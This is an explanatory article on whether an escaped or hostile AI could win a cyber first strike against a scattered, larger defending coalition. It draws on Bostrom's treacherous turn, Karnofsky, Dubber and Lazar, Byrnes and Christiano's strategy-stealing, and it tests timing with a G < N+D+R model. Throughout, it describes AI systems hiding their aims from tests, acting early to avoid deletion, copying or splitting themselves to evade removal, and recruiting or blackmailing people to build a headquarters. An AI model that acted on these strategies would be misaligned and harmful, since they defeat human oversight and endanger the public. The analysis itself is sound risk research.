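# Could a hostile AI win in cyberspace by striking first?

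## The question, the two sides and the terms

A first strike in cyberspace is an opening attack meant to secure the attacker's main gains before defenders respond. In writing on the risks of advanced AI, the attacker may be an AI system, and its opponents may have far more computers than it does. Whether such an attacker could win depends on how much it gains by moving first and whether those gains last.

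Suppose an AI system escapes from the company that built it and gains access to about 1 per cent of the world's AI chips. For some weeks it studies the software that hospitals, banks, power companies and cloud providers run, and nobody notices. Then, in the early hours of a public holiday, copies of it break into four hundred of these organisations at once. Each victim knows only about its own problems. Most of the world's computing power belongs to people who would want to stop the attack, but they would first have to learn of it and agree what to do. Can the AI take or destroy something by midday that they will never get back?

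A hostile AI is an AI system, or a group of its copies, that attacks computer systems for ends its operators or society oppose. The term covers both misused systems and escaped ones. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) treats a rogue AI as a possible new class of threat actor that would combine human or better-than-human thinking with the speed, reach and scale of software. The mass attack considered here resembles the hypothetical threat model in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026), which assumes an adversary without a state's resources who seeks profit across a large and varied population of victims. The paper argues that the damage could spread faster than people can respond.

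The other side is the defending coalition, which consists of the governments, companies, software maintainers and AI systems that would oppose the attacker. Each has its own networks, authority and interests. "Coalition" is a loose term here, since the members need not have agreed on anything beforehand.

### Outnumbered attacker, scattered defenders

People expect a hostile AI to be outnumbered because of who owns the chips. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Its data miss some chips, so the share is approximate. Epoch AI's separate best guess is that the world's working chips amount to about 16 million H100-equivalents (the H100 is an Nvidia chip used as the unit), and that the AI developers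 OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together have under 4 million. An AI that seized every chip at all three would still hold less than a quarter of the world total. The 1 per cent in the story is about 160,000 H100-equivalents.

So the defenders would probably have a compute majority, meaning that together they control most of the computing power available to run capable AI. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) explains that large compute owners can run better models than a rogue developer can, and that if models stop improving, these owners can still run more copies or faster ones. A more general argument, called strategy-stealing, is that a majority can copy whatever plan works for the minority.

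Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology describes a local version of the advantage in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025). A defender can place as much memory and processing power beside its own network as it can afford, while an intruder has to run on the victim's machines or send data in and out, and either may expose it. The advantage doesn't extend to work the attacker does on its own machines, such as searching open-source code for flaws.

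However, a majority of computing power is spread across many owners, who do not act as one. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent their capacity from cloud companies, while Google rents out much of its own to other firms, making that share unavailable to its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. The company that owns the chips, the laboratory that runs a model on them and the hospital under attack may be three separate parties, none of which can give the others orders. A target may also buy antivirus software from one company and protection against traffic floods from another, as Lohn points out, while a third party writes the software both depend on. National governments have the authority to penetrate a rival's networks, but companies mostly do not. Much critical infrastructure belongs to smaller organisations that cannot afford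 large security teams or the most talented defenders.

### How an intrusion works

Breaking into an organisation takes several steps. Michael Sulmeyer, a former US defence official for cyber policy, lists five in ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power*, a 2026 interview with him and Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI. The list goes back to a 2016 talk by Rob Joyce, then head of the hacking unit at the US National Security Agency.

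Suppose one of the four hundred victims is a hospital group. During *reconnaissance*, the AI works out which machines the group exposes to the internet, what they run and who administers them. *Entry* is its first access to a machine inside, perhaps through a software flaw or a stolen password. *Persistence* means keeping that access, for instance through a hidden program that survives a restart and looks like ordinary activity. *Movement* is then going from the first machine, which is rarely the one the AI needs, to others such as the backup server. The *effect* is the AI's goal, such as copying patient records, encrypting them or shutting equipment down.

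Each stage usually depends on the one before it, although Lohn notes that attackers run some stages in parallel and return to others. A misstep at any stage can expose the operation, so attackers often go slowly. Some flaws allow a shortcut. Heartbleed, a weakness in widely used encryption software, let attackers read users' private information directly from a server, with few defences in the way.

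Sulmeyer thinks AI may help most with persistence, because it is hard for a human to blend into a network's normal behaviour from a distance, and perhaps least with the effect. Attacking many organisations at once also raises the chance that at least one attack succeeds. If each of a hundred independent attempts had a 5 per cent chance of success, at least one would succeed more than 99 per cent of the time. That is enough for a criminal who will take any victim, but much less useful to an attacker whose plan needs one particular power company, or two hundred victims together.

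### The life of a flaw

Attackers often break into a system through a flaw in its software. Fixing a flaw takes three steps: someone discovers it, someone writes a patch (a software change that removes it), and the people who run the software install the patch. A zero-day is a flaw that the people able to fix it do not yet know about. A known flaw is one that someone has disclosed and developers have usually patched, but it remains open on systems that have not installed the patch. Attackers use both kinds, and publishing a patch can help them because they may be able to work out the flaw from the fix.

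Sulmeyer told ChinaTalk that success in cyberspace has generally depended on whether attackers can exploit a flaw before defenders find it, fix it and distribute the fix. The last step is often the slowest. Operators of critical infrastructure may run a system for months or years without interruption, and some software was written by companies that no longer exist, so nobody is left to issue a patch.

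The interview was prompted by Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that found flaws in widely used code that human experts and millions of automated tests had missed, one of them 27 years old. Buchanan, who advises Anthropic, called it by far the best automated system for this work. If he is right, Mythos was a capability jump, meaning a large rise in what the best AI system can do in much less time than defenders need to adapt. Who gets the new capability first then matters a great deal. Defensive lead time is how long defenders have access to a capability before attackers do, and it is negative when attackers have it first. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic tried to make the lead time positive by giving Mythos to selected software companies before others could build an equivalent.

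### Initiative and surprise

Initiative is the attacker's freedom to choose the time, the targets and the method. Surprise is the defenders' lack of warning about the time, the target or the technique. People tend to confuse the two, but either can exist without the other.

Buchanan recounts that Russian hackers manually caused a blackout in Ukraine in December 2015, then returned a year later with an automated tool called Crash Override, which cut the power for about an hour. The power grid was hardly a surprising target by then, but the date and the automated technique were new. Lohn uses the two blackouts to argue that a first attack does not guarantee that defenders can prevent the next. An attacker can also lose the initiative and still surprise the victim. Lohn gives the example of a cyber team that must strike on the day of a ground invasion. The team does not choose when to attack,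 but the victim may still have no idea what is coming.

Defenders prepare differently for each kind of surprise. They need constant monitoring, including on holidays, to catch an attack at an unexpected time. Unexpected targets are mainly a problem of coverage, which has to include the weak organisations nobody thought worth protecting. An unexpected technique, most clearly a zero-day, gets past defences that look for known methods, though it may still leave traces once the intruder starts to move through the network.

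Defenders may have especially poor warning of when an AI will attack. According to Lohn, defenders today set their level of alert more by political tension than by technical signs. A state about to attack may move troops or issue threats, but an escaped AI doesn't need to do either. If it prepares entirely on its own machines, defenders may have nothing to see.

### The offence-defence balance

Security scholars usually approach this question through the offence-defence balance, which compares how much attackers must spend to succeed with how much defenders must spend to stop them. The idea came from military studies, according to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), and Garfinkel and Dafoe applied it to cybersecurity in 2019 by asking what happens when both sides invest more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it more loosely as the relative advantage between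 attackers and defenders. Lohn doubts that any single definition is adequate, since writers have also applied the term to damage, coercion and inconvenience. Costs are also hard to measure, and he cites estimates for offensive operations that differ by six orders of magnitude.

The balance between offence and defence is also not the same for everyone. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) takes up Rebecca Slayton's argument that the balance depends on the cost of building and managing organisational capability, and that this cost falls unevenly. AI could therefore strengthen a large bank while a small water company falls further behind.

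Lohn went through the literature and collected nine claimed advantages for each side. He does not weigh them against each other, and finds no single answer to which side AI will help. Several of them pull in opposite directions when set side by side:

| Claimed advantages of defence | Claimed advantages of offence |
|---|---|
| Attackers must get through every layer | Attackers need only one success |
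| Attack takes time | Attackers choose when to strike |
| Defenders outnumber attackers | Defence has more bureaucracy |
| Defenders shape the digital terrain | Attackers choose whom to strike |
| Defenders can observe their own networks | Targets are easy to find |
| Defence can be resilient | Defence must keep systems reliable |
| Defenders can provide local computing resources | Attackers choose their goals |
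| Offence risks escalation | Defenders repeat the same weaknesses |
| Attackers lack legitimacy | Defenders rely on shared components |

The second row matters most for a first strike. Both claims can be true, because they concern different periods. The attacker chooses the moment before the defenders know anything, and the time an attack takes starts to matter once there is something for them to notice. Lohn suggests that long preparation helps explain why states set up access to foreign infrastructure in peacetime, and reports a suggestion that Russia's cyberattacks in 2022 were limited because its hackers had too little notice of the invasion. If AI cut preparation from months to days, the defenders' advantage would shrink, but a single stage that stayed slow would keep the whole campaign slow.

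In a thought experiment from the same work that bears on the compute majority, a superior defending AI finds and closes a million weaknesses, and an inferior attacking AI finds a thousand. If both search at random, the attacker needs only one of its thousand to be outside the defender's million to get in. If the defender instead finds everything the attacker finds, the attacker has no way in. Nobody has settled which case is closer to real software.

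Lohn also assumes in these lists that attackers are human. Fear of retaliation, arrest and lost public support restrains states and criminals, so the last two advantages of defence may be weaker against an AI that has already turned against its operators.

Experiments give some reason not to treat the right-hand column as conclusive. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports contests in which AI agents attacked each other's systems while defending their own. When a defence counted only if it kept services running, the difference between attack and defence was no longer statistically significant. This near-parity comes from one artificial setting where both sides play by the same rules. It leaves out the advantage an attacker gains by choosing when to strike, such as on a holiday weekend.

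### A timing test

The balance concerns cost, whereas a first strike depends on speed, so a side that spends its money better can still act too late. A simple test, devised for this reference, helps to keep the two apart.

Start the clock at the opening act of the strike. G is the time the attacker needs to secure an irreversible gain: something it obtains or destroys that defenders cannot recover, cancel or replace in time to matter. N is the time defenders take to notice the attack, D the time they take to decide what to do, and R the time they take to carry it out. Together these make up the response time. The first strike succeeds if

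G < N + D + R

Suppose the AI needs 6 hours to copy what it wants from the hospital group and destroy the backups. The defenders notice after 4 hours, take 3 more to decide whether to disconnect the network, and need another 5 to disconnect it everywhere. They finish 12 hours after the attack began, 6 hours after the AI did.

An obvious remedy is a pre-authorised response, a defensive action that software may take at once under rules approved beforehand. Suppose it cuts D almost to zero. The response then takes 9 hours, which is still longer than the 6 hours of G, so the defence loses. It must cut another 3 hours from N and R or make G longer. One way to lengthen G, which Lohn mentions, is to delay suspicious actions such as large file transfers until a person approves them. If such delays added 4 hours, G would be 10 and the 9-hour response would arrive in time.

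Among other simplifications, the test treats the response as fully effective once complete and gives the coalition a single response time, although each member has its own. If the attacker can get what it wants from a single victim, that victim's response time matters most, but if it needs hundreds of victims, the first to notice can warn the rest. Planting access weeks ahead shortens G, but it also gives defenders a chance to notice before the clock starts.

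The US National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) predicts that AI will speed up reconnaissance and the search for flaws, while checking alerts, coordinating teams and installing patches will be harder to speed up. G would then fall faster than the response time, at least at first. The publication also suggests that AI could favour defenders in the longer term, given sustained investment and coordination. These are expert judgements from a consultation, and it notes that there is no widely accepted way to measure AI's cyber capabilities.

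### Three views

One view is that a well-timed first strike could be decisive, because G may be short and a dispersed coalition may be slow. A second is that a larger, prepared defence wins even when it moves second, because it has fixed flaws and rehearsed its response before the attack. The third is that surprise in cyberspace brings only temporary gains. If defenders can restore what they lost and cancel what the attacker stole, no value of G satisfies the test, however slow the defenders are.

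Part of the disagreement is about what the attacker has in the opening hour, which depends on how long secret flaws stay secret and whether a jump in capability can reach attackers before defenders. Much of the rest is about the response time. N depends on how fast an attack spreads and how soon someone notices it, and incidents in 2026 are relevant here. D and R depend on how quickly separate organisations can act together and how much they let software do without human approval. The third view raises two more questions, which are what gains are really irreversible and how well an organisation can rebuild after failing to stop the strike.

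## The view that a well-timed first strike could be decisive

People who think a first strike could be decisive usually argue that a hostile AI would have good reason to behave well while it was too weak to win, so nobody would know it was hostile. Meanwhile, it would gather computers, money and access to other people's networks. It would attack when its chances were best, and it would need to succeed only once. By the time the defenders agreed on a response, the AI would have a permanent advantage.

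Writers who defend this argument imagine very different attackers. Some imagine a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human at nearly everything. Others imagine millions of copies of an AI about as capable as a skilled person, or a military hacking program that engineers could almost build from existing parts. A step that is easy for a superintelligence may be too hard for the AI in the earlier story, which has 1 per cent of the world's chips and a list of four hundred victims.

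### Hiding while weak

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the first step of such an attack the treacherous turn. In the excerpt published online as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, society spends years using driverless vehicles and military robots and learns that smarter machines are safer. Researchers then test a more general AI in a sandbox, a closed environment. It behaves better as it gets smarter, so they let it out. Once it is strong enough, it strikes "without warning or provocation". Good behaviour is the best strategy for a weak AI whatever its goals, so the tests could not reveal what it would do when strong.

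A made-up example shows the limits of such tests. Suppose researchers think there is a 60 per cent chance that a new AI is safe, a 30 per cent chance that it is dangerous in ways their tests would reveal, and a 10 per cent chance that it is dangerous and hiding it. The AI passes every test. This rules out the 30 per cent case and raises the chance that the AI is dangerous and hiding it to about 14 per cent. A thousand more tests of the same kind would not change that figure. The researchers need a different kind of evidence, such as a reading of the AI's plans from its internal workings.

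The AI may not even have a hostile plan for anyone to find at first. Bostrom also imagines an AI that wants to make its sponsor happy. For years it does this by being helpful, but eventually it becomes clever enough to see that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. If it is still too weak to get away with this, it hides the idea until it is stronger.

The treacherous turn explains when an AI would strike, but it doesn't show that the AI would win. For that Bostrom relies on a separate claim, which the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014) labels the first mover thesis: the first superintelligence could gain a decisive strategic advantage over every other intelligence. (Being first is also the usual objection to strategy-stealing, since a majority cannot copy a plan that has already beaten it.)

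The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues in *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* that a hostile AI could spend years or decades gathering resources and influence before striking, since it may be immortal. Barten and Martin's *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (2025) describes an early "blitz" as also plausible. An AI that expects its developer to delete it may prefer a small chance of winning to none, and may also overrate its chances. The paper cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who points out that a model facing replacement within months may have to act as soon as it has any chance at all.

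A commentary from LawAI, an institute that studies law and AI, describes how people's wish to switch off an AI that might resist them gives the AI a reason to act first, which in turn gives people more reason to switch it off. Each side attacks out of fear of the other, although conflict harms both. An AI under this pressure can still surprise people, but it has lost part of the initiative because its developer's schedule limits when it can strike. The decisive-strike argument assumes a patient attacker, and an AI can be patient only if it is somewhat safe from being replaced. It isn't clear that Bostrom's weak AI is.

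### Would earlier failures give warning?

If weaker AI systems tried and failed first, defenders would have time to prepare. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that people would use it well. In *Will there be warning shots?*, a web supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that an AI capable of winning would not make a clumsy attempt beforehand, so any earlier disaster would come from a much weaker system. People could draw the wrong lesson from such a disaster. If a terrorist used AI to make a bioweapon, for instance, AI companies might blame the terrorist and say they must hurry to build better defences.

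AI systems have already tried to escape in contrived laboratory tests, and Yudkowsky and Soares describe the public response to these warnings as "more or less, a collective shrug". They contrast AI developers with NASA's engineers, who understood their spacecraft well enough to trace the probable causes of the 1967 Apollo 1 fire and correct them. AI developers, they argue, mostly retrain a misbehaving model until the behaviour becomes rare, without learning what caused it. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* examines several possible warnings, including the misuse of AI against critical infrastructure, and finds it quite plausible that none will lead to an adequate response.

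These writers mainly ask whether a warning would persuade governments to restrain the development of superintelligence. Network defenders can learn from a failed attack whether or not it persuades governments. A hospital group that loses its backups to a weak AI can keep the next set offline, where a stronger AI would also find them harder to reach. Yudkowsky and Soares would probably reply that this is too little, since they believe humanity has "essentially already lost" once a rogue superintelligence exists. But the argument is meant to establish that claim, so the claim can't also be a reason to dismiss the backups.

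### Winning by numbers

Holden Karnofsky, who has written widely on AI risk, thinks the attacker need not be a superintelligence. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* he assumes AI systems that can do roughly what a person working remotely from a computer can do, and that cooperate to overthrow humanity. He leaves aside whether they would want to. In his example, training such a system takes 10^30 operations and running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second. The computing power used for training could therefore run copies for a total of

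10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds

or about 300 million years. The developer could run several hundred million copies for a year each, equal to something like 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money and rent more hardware until their numbers rivalled humanity's.

Karnofsky's assumptions also allow a rough estimate of the smaller attacker's capacity. An H100 can perform around 10^15 operations per second, enough to run ten copies, so the 160,000 H100-equivalents in the story could run 1.6 million, an enormous team of hackers. On the same assumptions, however, the other 99 per cent of the world's chips could run about 158 million copies. Real chips fall short of their maximum speed, and the coalition would not give all of its chips to defence, but it could match the attacker with a small fraction of them.

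Karnofsky considers the objection that a balance of power among many AI owners would protect the world. He replies that such a balance doesn't help if the AIs share goals that differ from humanity's and cooperate, because what matters then is the total strength of AIs compared with humans. But an attacker that most of the coalition's own AI systems have joined is no longer outnumbered, so we could infer little from its victory about an attacker with 1 per cent.

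He also describes a world in which people deliberately run very few AIs. One escaped AI could then copy itself onto hacked or rented servers with little competition for space. Carl Shulman, another writer on AI risk, compares this situation to dry tinder waiting for a spark. This attacker does start small, but it can take over computing power that nobody is using to run a defending AI. Neither of his scenarios covers the harder case for the attacker, in which reliable AI systems already work for the defenders on a large share of the world's chips.

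### A military agent that escapes

Dubber and Lazar (2025) give the most detailed account of the cyberattack itself in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*. They criticize writers on AI risk for describing loss of control vaguely, and propose the more concrete danger of a military program that plans and carries out cyber operations without human help. A state might build one as a deterrent that retaliates even after an enemy has destroyed the government. The state might then lose control of it, particularly if it rushed the program into service to keep up with rivals.

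One example shows what an attacker gains by choosing the moment. A government orders an AI agent to disrupt a foreign election. The agent breaks into the electoral commission and learns from internal documents that staff print the voter rolls a week before the vote. It waits, then wipes the servers and backups eight days before the vote. The same attack a few days later would have achieved much less, because the commission would have had paper copies.

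Dubber and Lazar go through the seven stages of the "kill chain", a model of cyberattacks from the arms company Lockheed Martin, and find AI tools that can handle each stage except the last, in which the agent acts on its objective. In 2025, they described a program that could reliably direct the whole operation as technically possible but not yet a reality. They expected it to become feasible if AI kept becoming able to complete longer tasks.

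Dubber and Lazar worry most about what happens after the agent escapes. It could copy itself across the world, or split its model into parts that run on separate machines and replace one another when defenders shut some down. Defenders could not be certain they had removed the agent until they had found every fragment. In response to the objection that large AI models would create noticeable traffic as they spread, Dubber and Lazar say that thieves took hundreds of gigabytes from companies such as the insurer Anthem without timely detection, and that the agent could put full copies only on idle chips and tiny programs everywhere else.

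Dubber and Lazar also concede that a model split across distant machines would run slowly, which limits how fast and how quietly it can act. This is a serious problem for a first strike. An agent spread over thousands of small machines may be very hard to remove, but it would be slow in the hours when it has to outpace the defenders. If it gathered on a few large clusters to work faster, defenders would have fewer places to shut down. Dubber and Lazar expect a rogue agent to be a persistent, barely visible presence instead of a single dramatic event. Their paper therefore gives more support to the claim that defenders might never get rid of a hostile AI than to the claim that it could win within hours.

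### Why loyal AI might not save the defenders

*What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (Byrnes, 2022) argues that the coalition could still fail in many scenarios, even with powerful and loyal AI systems. (An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI with roughly the breadth of human abilities.) One reason is that some technologies favour attack. With nuclear weapons, for example, one missile can destroy a city, so a defender has to stop every missile. A defending AI as clever as the attacker does not remove that imbalance.

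The nuclear danger is real, but it involves much more than cyberattack, because the hostile AI would have to take control of weapons or deceive the people who decide whether to launch them, or the sensors they rely on. Dubber and Lazar note that nuclear-armed states have publicly indicated a shared preference for keeping AI out of launch decisions. This preference makes direct control less likely, but it does not stop an AI from deceiving the people in charge.

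Another of Byrnes's reasons is that people may not trust their own AI. A defending AI would need deep access to a power company's systems to find and repair every flaw in them. The company's managers could reasonably refuse that access if they know that tests cannot distinguish a loyal AI from one that is hiding its aims. Fear of a treacherous turn therefore helps the attacker even when the defenders' AI is honest.

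Responsible owners may also be reluctant to use AI aggressively, and sometimes the law forbids it. Barten and Martin compare possible legal forms for a defending AI. A private security company's AI could protect its clients but would have few rights on anyone else's servers. A police AI could act only within its own country and only after someone had broken the law. An army's AI could act abroad, but it might start a war. A hostile AI, by contrast, can copy itself onto any server it breaks into and hire people with stolen money.

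Barten and Martin add that defenders may have lawful access to money, staff, public communication and help from the authorities. Many useful defences are also clearly legal, such as a company patching its own software or disconnecting its own network. The legal limits matter most when the attacker is running on machines whose owner is slow or unwilling to act, or is in another country.

Byrnes also thinks that a shortage of resources could hold back the good AIs, and he doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems. He considers extreme remedies, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI or relying on friendly AI that humans could no longer correct, but thinks they are unlikely to happen. His pessimism is more convincing for nuclear weapons than for hacking. Distrust and legal doubt mostly lengthen D, the time defenders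 take to decide. Pre-authorising responses could shorten D, but it would not restore a city that a nuclear weapon had destroyed.

### Only one attempt

A plan to defeat the whole coalition has to work the first time, because a failed attempt would expose the attacker. First attempts often go wrong. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) gives the example of the Mars Observer, an $813 million spacecraft that stopped communicating three days before it should have entered Mars orbit. Fuel vapours had probably leaked past a valve during the eleven-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. Yudkowsky is writing about humanity's first attempt to build a superintelligence safely, but a hostile AI planning its first strike has the same difficulty.

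The AI can rehearse parts of the plan by attacking copies of common software on its own machines and perhaps breaking into a few minor victims' systems. But it cannot find out in advance how thousands of administrators will react, or whether a cloud company will shut down a whole region on suspicion. Practising on real victims also risks alerting defenders before the strike.

The plan's chance of success depends on how many failed attacks it can tolerate. Suppose the AI attacks 200 organisations and has a 95 per cent chance of success against each, independently of the others. If it needs all 200 attacks to succeed, its chance is less than 1 in 28,000. If it needs only 180, its chance is above 99 per cent. But the attacks may not be independent. If they all rely on the same software flaw, and the software's maker fixed it the week before, most of them will fail.

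Defenders also get only one attempt. One reader pointed out in the comments on Yudkowsky's post that this is true of both sides in every war, and one side can still succeed. Germany's plan for getting past the Maginot Line, the French border fortifications, worked the first time. Another reader argued that France had expected the Germans to advance more slowly and its own forces to mobilise faster. In the timing test's terms, France overestimated G and underestimated its own response time. A coalition that has never practised could make the same mistakes.

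Dubber and Lazar instead reply that cyberspace is simpler than the physical world. Network traffic follows precise rules, so a program has less to misinterpret. They point to WannaCry and NotPetya, two self-spreading programs that caused more than $14 billion of damage in 2017 although neither could adapt to what it found. These cases are good evidence that crude software can do great harm without a human guiding each step. But an attacker that wants lasting power needs a particular result, and the size of the damage is a poor guide to whether an attack can achieve it.

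One possible reply is that a superintelligence would plan well enough to avoid such mistakes. In Karnofsky's summary of Bostrom, it would make better plans than humans could imagine and would never attempt a takeover that humans might detect and stop. This reply assumes a planning ability that nobody has demonstrated and that an attacker of roughly human skill would lack.

### From disruption to control

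A strike that knocked out power, payments and communications in several countries would not by itself give the AI control. The AI runs on computers that need electricity and cooling, so a long blackout would harm it too. Meanwhile, people could repair equipment, run some of it by hand and cut off the data centres they suspect. To gain control, the AI would have to prevent all this, and for that most versions of the argument rely on something other than hacking.

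| What the attacker must do | Is cyberattack enough? | Support for this step |
|---|---|---|
| Stay hidden until it strikes | No, it must also deceive its developers | Bostrom's reasoning about incentives |
| Break into many organisations at once | Yes | Dubber and Lazar found tools for most stages, but no complete system |
| Survive the clean-up | Perhaps, by spreading copies | Research on splitting models across machines; speed and secrecy unproven |
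| Stop people from rebuilding | Only if it can keep breaking in | Mostly assumed |
| Hold chips, factories and territory | No, it needs allies, robots or weapons | Assumed, with comparisons to coups and revolutions |

Karnofsky gives the fullest account of the last step. In his account, the AIs need a "headquarters", a property where they can run servers and factories without anyone shutting them down. They might use deception, blackmail or sincere promises to recruit people, who would rent the servers in their own names. In time the headquarters could have enough weapons and human allies that governments would hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries. This step depends on persuasion and physical force, and hacking only supports it.

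Military robots could more directly turn a successful cyberattack into physical force. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes how AI with strong hacking abilities might seize autonomous weapons that a military has already deployed. Seizing a fraction of the armed forces might be enough, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when these could keep other forces from intervening. This would work only if the military had deployed enough of these weapons and its remaining soldiers were unable or unwilling to fight back, and soldiers may be more willing to resist an AI than a general.

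The headquarters also creates a timing problem. If the AI builds it before the strike, defenders have months to notice. If the AI builds it afterwards, the strike has to keep defenders from recovering for months, which is much harder than beating their response by a few hours. Barten and Martin describe an attacker that builds afterwards, using chaos and extortion to gain time and then paying or blackmailing people to build robots. They do not show that the chaos would last long enough.

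Yudkowsky and Soares's book includes a detailed story of how disaster might happen, but Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* notes that they offer it only as an example, since nobody can know the details. That is a fair point about a superintelligence, whose methods people may be unable to predict, but it is less persuasive for an AI of roughly human ability running on 1 per cent of the world's chips, because people can examine each step it would have to take.

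## The view that a larger, prepared defence wins even when it moves second

People who expect the coalition to win usually point first to its size. With 99 per cent of the world's chips, the defenders could run the same searches for flaws as the hostile AI, many times over, and repair what they found before it struck. The strategy-stealing argument builds on this intuition, and part of it has a mathematical proof. But the proof does not account for the order of moves, and a coalition that moves second must do most of its work before it knows it has an enemy.

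### Ninety-nine groups against one

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019), an AI alignment researcher, describes the assumption that for every plan an AI could use to influence the long-run future, a human group of similar size has a comparable plan. He imagines that AI systems with their own goals control 1 per cent of the world's resources and humans control the rest. The humans could split into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI systems. If each group can gain influence as effectively as the AI systems can, the groups together should keep about 99 per cent of all influence. Christiano wants this influence to be flexible, because people don't yet know what they will want to do with it.

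The proof is in Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. Players choose their actions at the same time and then divide a fixed prize under rules that treat everyone alike. Suppose there are 100 equal groups, one of them the AI, and the other 99 each choose their actions by the AI's method. Call the AI's expected share s. Since the rules are the same for everyone, each of the other groups also expects s, and the shares must add up to the whole prize:

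100 × s = 1

The AI therefore expects 1 per cent of the prize and the humans 99 per cent. More generally, Taylor proves that for any whole number k above 1, a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players can secure at least (k − 1)/k of the prize. A coalition with 99 per cent of the players can secure at least 99 per cent of the prize, since k is 100, but one with 60 per cent can be sure of only half, since the largest k that fits is 2.

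A commenter on Taylor's post points out that no stronger guarantee is possible, because a slim majority can lose ground even when it knows the other side's choices in advance. In a simple example, five people with a dollar each choose red or blue. Everyone who picked the more popular colour pays a dollar, and those who picked the other colour share the money. Two allies choose one red and one blue. The other three start with $3 of the $5, but finish with $2.50 if they split two and one, and with nothing if they all choose the same colour.

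The 99 groups do not have to coordinate, which makes the result more useful for a coalition as scattered as this one. But each group has to be as well organised as the AI and has to know how the AI chooses its actions. Taylor also notes that the best way to gain resources depends on one's position, so it is unclear what copying someone in a different position would mean. A hospital, for example, gains nothing by breaking into its own systems, but it can study hospital software for weeks as the AI does, perhaps through a security company, and then repair the flaws instead of exploiting them.

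### Stopping a minority without copying it

Finally, Christiano argues that a large majority doesn't have to copy a minority, because it can stop the minority from doing harm. For instance, cloud companies could shut off the servers that the AI rents, banks could freeze its accounts, and police could arrest anyone it had hired.

Another of Taylor's theorems shows how much a majority might gain by acting together. In her example, only players who choose the same action as the majority get any of the prize. If the 99 groups secretly pick one of 1,000 actions at random, the AI has a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing it and otherwise gets nothing. Administrators do something similar when they change every password on a network and tell only the legitimate users. This strategy is vulnerable to spying, which Taylor thinks is easier for a small coalition than for a large one. For example, an intruder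 who can read the administrators' messages will also get the new passwords.

To stop the AI, the majority must also know that it exists, find its machines and agree to act. Copying its strategy requires less, because each group could ask what an attacker of its own size might do and prepare for that without having found one.

### When the attacker moves first

The name "strategy-stealing" comes from a proof that favours the first player in games such as noughts and crosses. Suppose the second player had a plan that always won. The first player could make any opening mark and then follow that plan as if moving second, since an extra mark never hurts. Both players would then win, which is impossible, so no such plan exists. Taylor avoids the question of order by having everyone move at once, but a hostile AI and its victims do not move simultaneously.

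One reader raised this problem in a comment on Christiano's post. A hidden AI's best option may be a single strike that nobody can block. Humans could in principle attack the AI with overwhelming force, but only if they knew it was there. The reader compared this to a duel between two equally fast gunfighters. Either can plan to shoot first, but copying that plan after the other has fired is useless. Another reader replied that strategy-stealing requires only that an equally good plan exist, not that humans copy the AI's plan. That is correct, but humans can't use a plan that depends on knowing about the AI if they don't know it exists.

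The objection is weaker where it assumes that nobody can block the strike, because the size of the defence then cannot matter. A case where the attack takes time is more informative. Suppose 100 equal groups own the world's chips and the AI is one of them. Each day, every group under the AI's control takes over one more, so the number it controls doubles daily until the coalition responds. A coalition that responds after three days still has 92 groups against the AI's 8, but after six days it has only 36 against 64.

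An attacker that starts with a share p of the chips reaches half of them after

log₂(0.5 ÷ p)

doublings. This is 5.6 doublings for a share of 1 per cent and 9.0 for a share of 0.1 per cent. Cutting the attacker's chips to a tenth therefore gives the defenders only 3.3 more doublings in which to respond. If an attacker can turn captured chips against their owners, a large majority buys less time than its size suggests.

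Real attacks would probably spread less smoothly, because the AI would take the easiest targets first and the largest chip owners have good security teams. The four hundred victims in the story are mostly hospitals, banks and power companies, which own few AI chips, so the AI could break into all of them by midday and still be outnumbered almost 99 to 1. To threaten the defenders' compute majority, it would have to capture or disable large data centres.

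### What the majority cannot copy

Christiano lists eleven ways strategy-stealing could fail. Another reader replied to the first-strike objection that three of these already covered it: human fragility, recklessness and competing preferences.

Christiano uses "fragility" to mean that people need to stay alive. An AI that cares nothing for them can threaten to release a plague or wreck the ecosystems they rely on. He adds that machines rely on complex infrastructure, so humans may have the advantage instead. Human fragility explains why an attack on hospitals could hurt people more than any retaliation would hurt the AI. But it has little to do with surprise, since the AI would have the same advantage if it announced the attack a month ahead.

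An AI that doesn't mind risking the world can also use methods that careful people would refuse, such as releasing a self-spreading program that nobody can recall. Christiano doesn't think this matters much, because it seems much easier to cause extinction on purpose than by accident. That reason is weaker for smaller disasters, such as a long blackout, which a careless attacker could cause by accident.

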